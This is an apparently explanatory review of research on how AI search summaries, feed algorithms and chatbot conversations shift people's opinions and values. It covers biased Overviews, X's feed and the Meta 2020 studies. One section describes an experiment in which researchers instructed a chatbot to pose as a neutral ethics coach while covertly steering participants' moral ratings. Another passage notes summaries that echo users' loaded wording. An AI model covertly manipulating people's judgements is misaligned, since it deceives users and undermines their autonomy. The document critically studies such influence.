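A few years ago, the woman with the sore knee would have got a list of pages and chosen which to open. She might have seen a hospital that recommended exercise, a clinic that sold scans and a forum where someone regretted not having a scan. The ranking would have influenced her, since people mostly open the top few results. But she could have seen that the sources disagreed and that the clinic stood to profit from scans.

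With an Overview, Google's system also chooses which claims to take from those pages and how to word them. She gets a conclusion with some links. If the summary leaves out the person on the forum who disagreed, she can't tell that anyone did unless she scrolls down.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Half of the Overviews cited eight or more pages. Nearly 30% of the sites they cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so Overviews do not just summarize those results.

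*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the text of 2.8 million AI and traditional search results and found less variety in the AI results in every category of information.

A single answer can also hide where a claim comes from. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. Someone who found the post in a list of results could have noticed whose website it was on.

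### A one-sided summary of a balanced page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write each summary about only the benefits or only the harms.

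The summary only repeated information from the results on the same page, but it still changed people's attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who saw a benefit summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points lower. The two summary groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, although both saw the same twelve results.

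The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The table shows the effect size (*d*) for how far each kind of summary moved people towards the position it favoured.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use the product | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

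Summaries with warnings seem to have affected intentions and policy views more than summaries with promises did, but the difference could be due to chance.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they described harms. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits most influenced people who said they knew little about the topic and people who generally trusted AI. Summaries of harms also had more influence on intentions and policy support among people who trusted AI. About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had included an AI summary, but the results were similar when these participants were excluded.

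The researchers made these summaries one-sided on purpose. Participants couldn't click on any of the results and took the survey immediately afterward. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions, not values.

### Earlier experiments on search rankings

Researchers worried about search engines' influence on people long before AI summaries existed. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the US and India. They gave undecided voters a mock search engine that placed pages favouring one candidate at the top. This increased support for that candidate by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect.

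Few participants noticed the bias. In one experiment with more than 2,000 people, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted even further towards the favoured candidate, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication from Epstein's group. This is consistent with the writing experiments, where warning people about the bias didn't help.

The group cites more than a dozen full or partial replications, although several are its own. The effect seems real, but the percentages are easy to misread because they are relative increases. If half the participants supported a candidate beforehand, a 44% effect would raise that to about 72%. Many of the American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew very little. The effect was considerably smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign,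 who had plenty of other information. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't test whether any search engine has used one to favour a candidate.

A later experiment from the group, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), comes closer to today's AI summaries because it showed some people a box with a direct answer above a biased ranking. People who saw the box opened 21% fewer results, but there was no clear sign that the box made them easier to sway. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1% with the ranking alone and by 48.7% with the box, a difference that could easily be chance.

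### What happens when the summaries disappear

Overviews reduce clicks in ordinary use too. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studied 1,065 US adults who agreed to install an extension in desktop Chrome for two weeks. The extension hid every Overview for one group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group used Google as normal, and a third group went straight to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

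About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people in the control group, who saw the Overviews, clicked through to an average of 0.38 outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews were hidden. That is a fall of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. With the Overview, 72% of these searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without it. Only Overviews at the very top of the page had this effect. The two groups did about the same number of searches, so people didn't use the time they saved to look up more things.

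The summaries didn't make search seem any better. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of participants in each group hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure. But these ratings only measure how good the results seemed, and people may be satisfied with a wrong answer if they don't realise it's wrong.

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less and were less satisfied, but so many dropped out or got around the extension that the comparison isn't reliable. AI Mode may soon matter more, because Google announced in May 2026 that some searches would open an interactive AI interface instead of a list of links (Pew Research Center, *Google announces changes to Search*, 2026).

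### Does less clicking mean more dependence?

Overviews may increase people's epistemic dependence on Google, meaning their reliance on it for beliefs they don't check or no longer can. People who don't open the sources aren't checking what they read in the summary.

But clicks are a poor measure of whether people check what they read. Even without an Overview, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to another site, and someone who wants to know when a match starts has little need for a second source. A person who opens one page and believes it hasn't checked anything either, because they depend on that page instead of on Google.

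The pages people skip may also be less credible than the ones the summary cites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while first-page results averaged 0.65. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit accounted for 14% of the cited pages and 41% of first-page results. Aral and colleagues instead found that AI search cited fewer credible sources than traditional search. Their data were older and, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, their measure was coarser, so the newer result is probably a better guide to Overviews in 2026.

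The answers are mostly right. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi asked Google 4,326 difficult factual questions. The AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. On this evidence, someone who reads only the summary could well be better informed than someone who skims three poor web pages.

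Readers who want to check an Overview can't always rely on its links. Between the two tests, the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. One Overview said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. Of its three linked sources, one gave no date, one was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years.

Oumi found that the cited sources failed to support a third of the claims in the Overviews, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that they failed to support 11%. Oumi asked harder questions and compared each claim only with the passages Google had linked to, whereas Xu and her colleagues used software to check claims against the whole page. The lower figure is therefore probably closer to what someone who read the full sources would find.

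Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in the browser experiment. Yet Aral and colleagues describe an experiment in which links made people trust an answer more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Links may therefore reassure people without leading them to check the answer.

The evidence on what people learn from AI summaries is mixed. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from ordinary web searches, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn partly by finding and combining sources themselves, which a summary does for them.

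The economist Germán Reyes reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 210 undergraduates, who had 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write an essay. Those who could use AI learned more, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. Students who had AI explain concepts improved more in the essays they later wrote without it than students who had it write for them.

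Someone who glances at an Overview about knee pain is probably more like the participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments, because nobody has asked the searcher to write an essay on the subject. This hardly matters for many searches, but it matters more when a person needs to weigh reasons, such as when deciding whether to have an operation.

The browser experiment also provides some evidence that its users had not become dependent on AI summaries by early 2026. When the extension hid the summaries, people went back to opening websites, searched about as often as before and didn't seem to miss anything.

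But good answers could make people more dependent. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, another paper from Epstein's group, suggests that simple searches train people to trust whatever is at the top. Someone who asks for the capital of Kentucky finds the right answer at the top, and after hundreds of such searches may trust the top result just as much when a question has no single right answer. If this is true, Overviews could gain more influence over people's opinions as they become more accurate on facts.

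### Political topics and loaded questions

That influence could shift the average opinion or only move people's opinions in different directions, depending on which way the summaries lean. Two Australian audits give some idea of how the summaries vary.

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student, analysed more than 17,000 Google results on politics and news from April to June 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly half of the searches produced an AI Overview. Overviews on political issues were longer and more detailed than those on political news, but often lacked prominent links to sources. For some searches, especially about politicians and sensitive topics, Google displayed a message saying that no Overview was available but not why.

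Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found Overviews for only 7.5% of trending US searches about politics. Different countries and dates may explain part of the gap. Trending searches also tend to follow the day's news, and Google seems to be more cautious about breaking news than about long-running issues, which are more likely to involve people's values.

The wording of a search also affects the AI overview. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared neutral searches with ones that a believer might type, over a week in January 2026. The searches covered "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather, and the "15-minute city", a planning idea that some people see as a plot to monitor and control residents. Overviews mostly rejected the conspiracy theories, though often just by calling them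 misinformation. But 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. This was more of a problem with loaded searches such as "15 minute city segregation".

Google told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that Overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content "to the words in your query". Ordinary results for loaded searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. If summaries generally follow the user's wording, they would tend to confirm what each person already suspects. Like sycophantic chatbots, they could push opinions further apart without changing the average. Neither audit tested whether readers changed their minds.

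### Could the effects build up?

People in Agarwal and Sen's control group averaged about 98 searches in two weeks. If 42% of those searches produced an Overview, each person would get more than 1,000 Overviews a year on one computer. Most of them probably have nothing to do with values. For example, half of the trending searches in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's sample were about sport.

Repetition could still matter. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), also from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger and larger shifts in opinion. But this effect depends on a consistent bias, and people search for many topics. To change someone's values, summaries on unrelated subjects would have to keep favouring the same value.

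The summaries may lean towards caution, and so favour security over independence or excitement. Participants in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues found summaries of harms somewhat more useful than summaries of benefits, so a company that adjusted its summaries to please users might end up with more warnings, whether the topic is milk, travel or knees. This is speculation, because the audits didn't check which values the summaries favour.

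No published study appears to have tracked people's values over years of searching. The experiment on mock results pages took most people less than five minutes, and the one with the browser extension lasted two weeks. Researchers could use a similar extension to hide Overviews from one group for a year or more, and give both that group and a comparison group Schwartz's values questionnaire before and after. They would have to persuade participants to keep the extension installed, and would have to account for the AI summaries participants still saw on their phones.

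## Feed algorithms on X, Facebook and Instagram

Unlike an AI search summary, a feed picks posts for people who haven't typed a question. In an experiment on X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on current politics to the right, and switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. Earlier experiments on Meta's Facebook and Instagram found no detectable change in political attitudes. These results may be compatible, because the Meta experiments only changed the feeds of people already used to an algorithm.

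### How a feed ranks posts

The algorithms behind large social media platforms mostly choose posts they predict a user will view, click, watch or otherwise engage with, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. In outline, the software gathers candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each one, combines those estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed.

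Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A photo of a friend's dog, with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, scores 0.2. A post insulting a politician, with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The feed ranks the insult first, although the user is less likely to like it.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without scoring them. In 2023 X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which also showed posts from accounts they didn't follow.

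### Seven weeks on X

That choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. In July 2023 they recruited active US users, asked which feed each one used, and then paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly chosen feed. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default. The researchers could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it and off for people who had been using it.

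Switching on the feed algorithm moved people's policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations. It also moved their views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump 0.08 standard deviations towards calling them unacceptable, and their views of the war in Ukraine 0.12 towards the Kremlin's position. On a measure that combined all these questions, the shift was 0.12, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

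The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). The combined estimate was −0.004 standard deviations.

Switching the algorithm off changed the combined measure of opinions by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off was their most striking finding (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

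The table shows each group's average answers. "Republican priorities" are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president.

| Feed before | Feed during the study | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
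| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. This is only rough evidence, because users who had picked the chronological feed were older and more educated, and read more news on X. But it suggests the effect may level off within weeks instead of growing for as long as someone uses the feed.

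The direction of the shift fits what the algorithm showed people. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The share from political activists was 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one, and the share from news organisations was 26.7% and 11.3%. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats and non-Democrats alike, but Democrats' opinions hardly moved. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

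This slant could have arisen without anyone choosing it. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

### Why opinions didn't move back

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative activists (0.18 standard deviations). The number of liberal accounts and news outlets people followed did not increase.

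If the algorithm shows a user a persuasive post by an unfamiliar activist, the user may follow the account. The activist's posts will then still appear if the user returns to the chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from every account the user follows. Gauthier and colleagues examined what participants' chronological feeds would have contained after the seven weeks. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants provided feeds at that stage, so the exact figure is uncertain.

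This matters for value drift because part of the change is stored outside the person, in the list of accounts they follow. People will probably forget an argument they read once, but the list stays the same until they edit it, and the accounts on it supply new arguments every day. The influence can therefore continue after its original source is gone. The EU requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but switching to that feed would not remove the influence, because the user would still follow the same accounts.

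Users could remove the accounts in a few minutes, but most would have no reason to, since they picked them themselves and presumably like them. It is less clear whether they would still endorse the list if they knew how an algorithm had narrowed the options.

The accounts people followed are probably only part of the explanation. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people with an anti-Zelensky view by 7.4 percentage points, but it raised the share following any conservative account by only 3.7 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and others may have kept an opinion once they had formed it.

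The people who switched the algorithm off had started using it before the study began, so the researchers couldn't observe whether their opinions changed when they started. Those people may also have differed from users who preferred the chronological feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't change the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

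### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a group of outside academics ran experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), consenting users were moved from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The change of feed did not significantly affect affective polarisation, polarisation on issues or political knowledge.

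Other changes to the feed gave similar results. Iyer describes an experiment that removed reshared posts and another that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment with about 63,000 users in which removing political adverts for six weeks also had no measurable effect on polarisation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs.

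Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as writing that their findings "rule out even modest effects" and temper expectations that feed algorithms directly polarise individuals.

The X experiment suggests a narrower reading of the study by Guess and colleagues. That study took people off an algorithm, as did the half of the X experiment that found no effect. By 2020, Facebook's algorithm could already have influenced which pages users followed and which groups they joined, and a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from both. To measure the algorithm's effect on users' opinions, researchers would have needed people who had never used it.

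Experiments in which people left Facebook fit this explanation fairly well, because people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation, and one from 2020 in which fewer people reported voting for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

But the platforms may have different effects. People are more likely to go to X for politics than to other social media, and X's algorithm leaned to one political side. Nobody has yet published an experiment that switches the algorithm on for new Facebook users. The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest, because neither the X experiment nor that of Guess and colleagues found any change in affective polarisation. The X experiment instead found changes in opinion about particular policies and events.

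### Did Meta's emergency measures hide an effect?

Critics also object that Facebook's algorithm wasn't operating normally at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for much of it the control group saw a feed with less misinformation than usual.

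Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from such sources was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Much of that difference may therefore have come from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and that the dates don't match exactly.

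*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). The Wall Street Journal, reporting on the editorial, said the measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces part of the Journal's report.

The criticism seems strong for the findings on misinformation but weaker for those on attitudes. If Facebook's usual algorithm hardened people's views more than the emergency version did, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of leaving the usual one. But participants had spent almost six weeks on their assigned feeds before election day. Switching off the algorithm on X in 2023 also had no effect on attitudes, and there is no record of similar emergency measures there, although X could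 have changed its algorithm without telling anyone.

In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the data scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu raises the same problem with the experiment on untrustworthy sources. Rizoiu adds that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant saw on Facebook each day, and that a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice. It would be surprising if such a small change had altered attitudes formed over decades.

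Some critics also question the studies' independence. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, the academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could not censor the findings. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, judged the research rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

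### Moving hostile posts up or down

Affective polarisation can change when researchers reorder the posts most likely to cause it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as the posts loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and classed it as hostile if it had at least four of them.

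Piccardi and colleagues left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added about eleven a day for others. The researchers then asked everyone how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare the size of this change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. About three-quarters of the participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X.

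Less hostile content also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but the surveys after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. No later survey tested whether the warmer feelings lasted.

A longer experiment found a similar effect. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative algorithms with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The changes included promoting constructive posts and adding news from reliable outlets. On average, the algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. The full effect might be larger, because the browser extension that applied the algorithms worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

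Months of treatment clearly didn't produce a much bigger effect than a week had in Piccardi and colleagues' study, though the algorithms differed too much for a precise comparison. As in the table of opinions on X, the effect may have reached its limit quickly. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a stable level, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. They also found that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Trust is closer to a person's general outlook than an opinion about Ukraine is, but it was one of many outcomes they measured, so the result needs confirming.

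### How long would a change in values take?

One reading of the X experiment is that opinions change before political identity does. A person who spends years worrying about crime and immigration might eventually start to feel like a Republican. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* similarly suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

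On the other reading, the opinions moved because they were shallow. Few people have a settled view of a foreign president, so their answer depends on what they have read lately. They can change that answer without becoming more conservative in any deeper sense. The shift in the same direction on three subjects could be a sign of changing values, but American conservatives in 2023 tended to hold all three positions together, so a user could have picked up the whole set from a few activists. The evidence that the effects level off early also slightly favours this reading.

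The existing experiments were too short to detect a gradual effect of feeds on polarisation. Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, explains the problem in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* The first Meta experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation above about 0.03 standard deviations. Nationwide, affective polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or about 0.03 a year. Even if feeds had caused growth at that full rate, the effect over a three-month experiment would have been less than 0.01 standard deviations.

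By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people such a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. If a feed moved people's political identity at the rate Cunningham gives for polarisation, and the effect didn't fade, a three-month study would need about 340,000 people in each group, a one-year study about 21,000, and a five-year study about 850. If the feed caused only a fifth of that growth in polarisation, the five-year study would need about 21,000. Measuring people beforehand would reduce these numbers, but values usually change slowly, so a study of them should probably plan for several years.

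Keeping people in a study for that long would be difficult. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, less than six months later. Researchers would also need to survey people repeatedly because, in a single final survey, a shift that stopped after two months would look much the same as one that had grown slowly for years.

Even a long experiment could miss effects that pass between people. If a feed makes someone's friends more hostile, that person may become more hostile too, whichever feed they use. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are better at measuring effects on individuals than effects on a whole society. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would have measured. Still, he doubts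 that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation, because it had been growing for 20 years before these platforms existed and didn't increase similarly in other countries. To capture effects that pass between people, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, or compare places that adopted a medium at different times, as they have done with television.

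## Chatbot conversations about moral and political questions

The feed experiments measured opinions about politicians and policies. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring values. In one, people spent five minutes with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their moral judgements, and their ratings were still different two weeks later. Some of those ratings would probably have changed anyway, so the two-week result is weaker evidence than it appears. In the other, by Rahman and colleagues, a neutral chatbot briefly changed how people ranked their values.

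### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again.

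For four of the eight acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was steering. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to repair the harm. If the rating was below 5, it brought up aggravating points, such as lasting damage or a neglected duty. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

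About two weeks later, 47 people returned and rated all eight acts again. The table shows their average immorality ratings. The last row includes only 26 of them, because the other 21 had given the chatbot no reason to argue for strictness.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
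| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence is indirect, since someone can notice such an attempt without finding the chatbot especially convincing.

The paper reports effect sizes (*d*) of about 0.8 to 1.05 for the shift towards leniency, which would be very large for a five-minute conversation. However, these figures appear to be relative to the spread of people's average ratings, which is narrow. Individual ratings of each act in a pilot study had a standard deviation of 2 to 2.8 points, so the two-week shift of 0.67 points is about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation on that scale.

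It is also doubtful that anyone's values changed. Someone who had adopted a more lenient standard would presumably want milder punishments too, but ratings of deserved punishment moved little and inconsistently. The same people's average rating of the four acts the chatbot hadn't discussed also barely changed. They seem to have reconsidered particular cases rather than become more lenient in general.

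### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Suppose a participant would normally give the manager a 6 but gives an 8 because of a bad day at work. Two weeks later, the rating will probably be closer to 6, whatever a chatbot said in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which means that unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In many experiments this does little harm, because some people start too high, others start too low, and the movements cancel. It matters a great deal here because the chatbot nearly always argued high ratings down and low ratings up, towards the middle of the scale, and they would drift that way without it.

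The control row in the table can't settle the matter, because it combines high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ratings, which tend to rise. The paper's overall persuasion score has the same problem. Two weeks later, it averaged 0.158 for the cases the chatbot had argued and 0.030 for the control cases. The score counted movement towards the middle as a success for the argued cases, but for the control cases it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift towards the middle largely cancelled out.

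Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement by splitting the control cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. The difference was fairly clear for strictness (*p* = 0.008) and only just passed the usual threshold for leniency (*p* = 0.045), so the immediate effect is probably real.

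The control chat was still a weak comparison. After five minutes of talking about cats, people may simply repeat the rating they gave before. Discussing the manager gives them a reason to reconsider, which might soften an extreme rating even if the chatbot took no side.

The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, control cases that had started above 5 fell significantly (*p* = 0.005), while the cases the chatbot had argued down stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as proof that persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But the control cases may have fallen by about the same total amount, only over two weeks instead of within five minutes. In that case, the chatbot had no lasting effect. The paper doesn't report the comparison that would test this, between the two sets' total change from the first rating to the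 last.

The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The further change was not statistically significant, and regression to the mean alone could have produced it.

A better experiment would randomly choose whether the chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating, so that it sometimes argued for raising an 8 to a 9. It would also give the control group a neutral conversation about the same act. If high ratings that the chatbot had pushed higher were still higher two weeks later, regression to the mean couldn't explain the change.

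### A chatbot with no side to argue

Rahman and colleagues measured people's values directly and did not give their models a side to argue. Each participant advised three strangers whose own interests conflicted with their obligations to others. One had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked their current city. An 18-year-old had a sports scholarship, but their stepfather wanted a lawyer in the family. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from a younger sibling who had a learning disability and needed a lot of care.

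Participants received the dilemmas in varying order and had help from AI only with the second. They answered a different set of questionnaire items after each dilemma, so the researchers could compare their values before the AI conversation, right after it and one task later.

The shift towards personal goals, relative to people who had only read a text, was *d* = 0.51 with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini. Almost all the shift came from self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's circle of values that covers achievement and power. People mostly gave their own success more weight than before, and did not report caring much less about others.

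The gap between the groups had almost closed by the next task, mostly because the effect faded and partly because the people who had only read a text shifted slightly towards personal goals.

This experiment is better controlled than the one in Hong Kong, since everyone read AI-written material about the same dilemma and the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Its main weakness is that the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so people may have changed their views because they thought about the problem for longer. How much they liked or trusted the model did not predict how far their views changed.

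Participants also reused words and ideas from their chats in the advice they wrote. Their advice overlapped more with their own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. But there was no sign that different people's advice became more alike, so a researcher who checked only for that would have missed the common shift in values.

### Why the results differ on persistence

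One difference is that the Hong Kong chatbot argued for a conclusion. Someone who accepts that the manager was under pressure can remember that reason and use it again when the same case comes up. The models in the American study gave considerations on both sides and left the matter open, so people had less to remember. The conversation probably just made them think more about ambition, and the effect faded once they started thinking about another family's problem.

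The two studies also tested different things. Teng and colleagues showed people the same eight acts each time, while Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items. It is much harder to find an effect with new material, but the test is more relevant because a changed value should also show up in cases nobody has discussed.

Whether a conversation deliberately pushes people toward a value may matter more than how researchers measure the change. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, whose effects lasted four weeks, far longer than those of their own neutral conversations. This suggests that a deliberate enough push can produce a lasting shift in values. But the difference may not be real, since regression could account for much of what seemed to last in Hong Kong. Nobody has yet had a chatbot argue for a value such as achievement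 and then measured people's whole ranking of values weeks later.

### How far deliberate persuasion can go

Ordinary assistants seldom try to persuade anyone, so experiments with chatbots that do try give a rough upper limit on how much a single everyday conversation could change someone's opinions.

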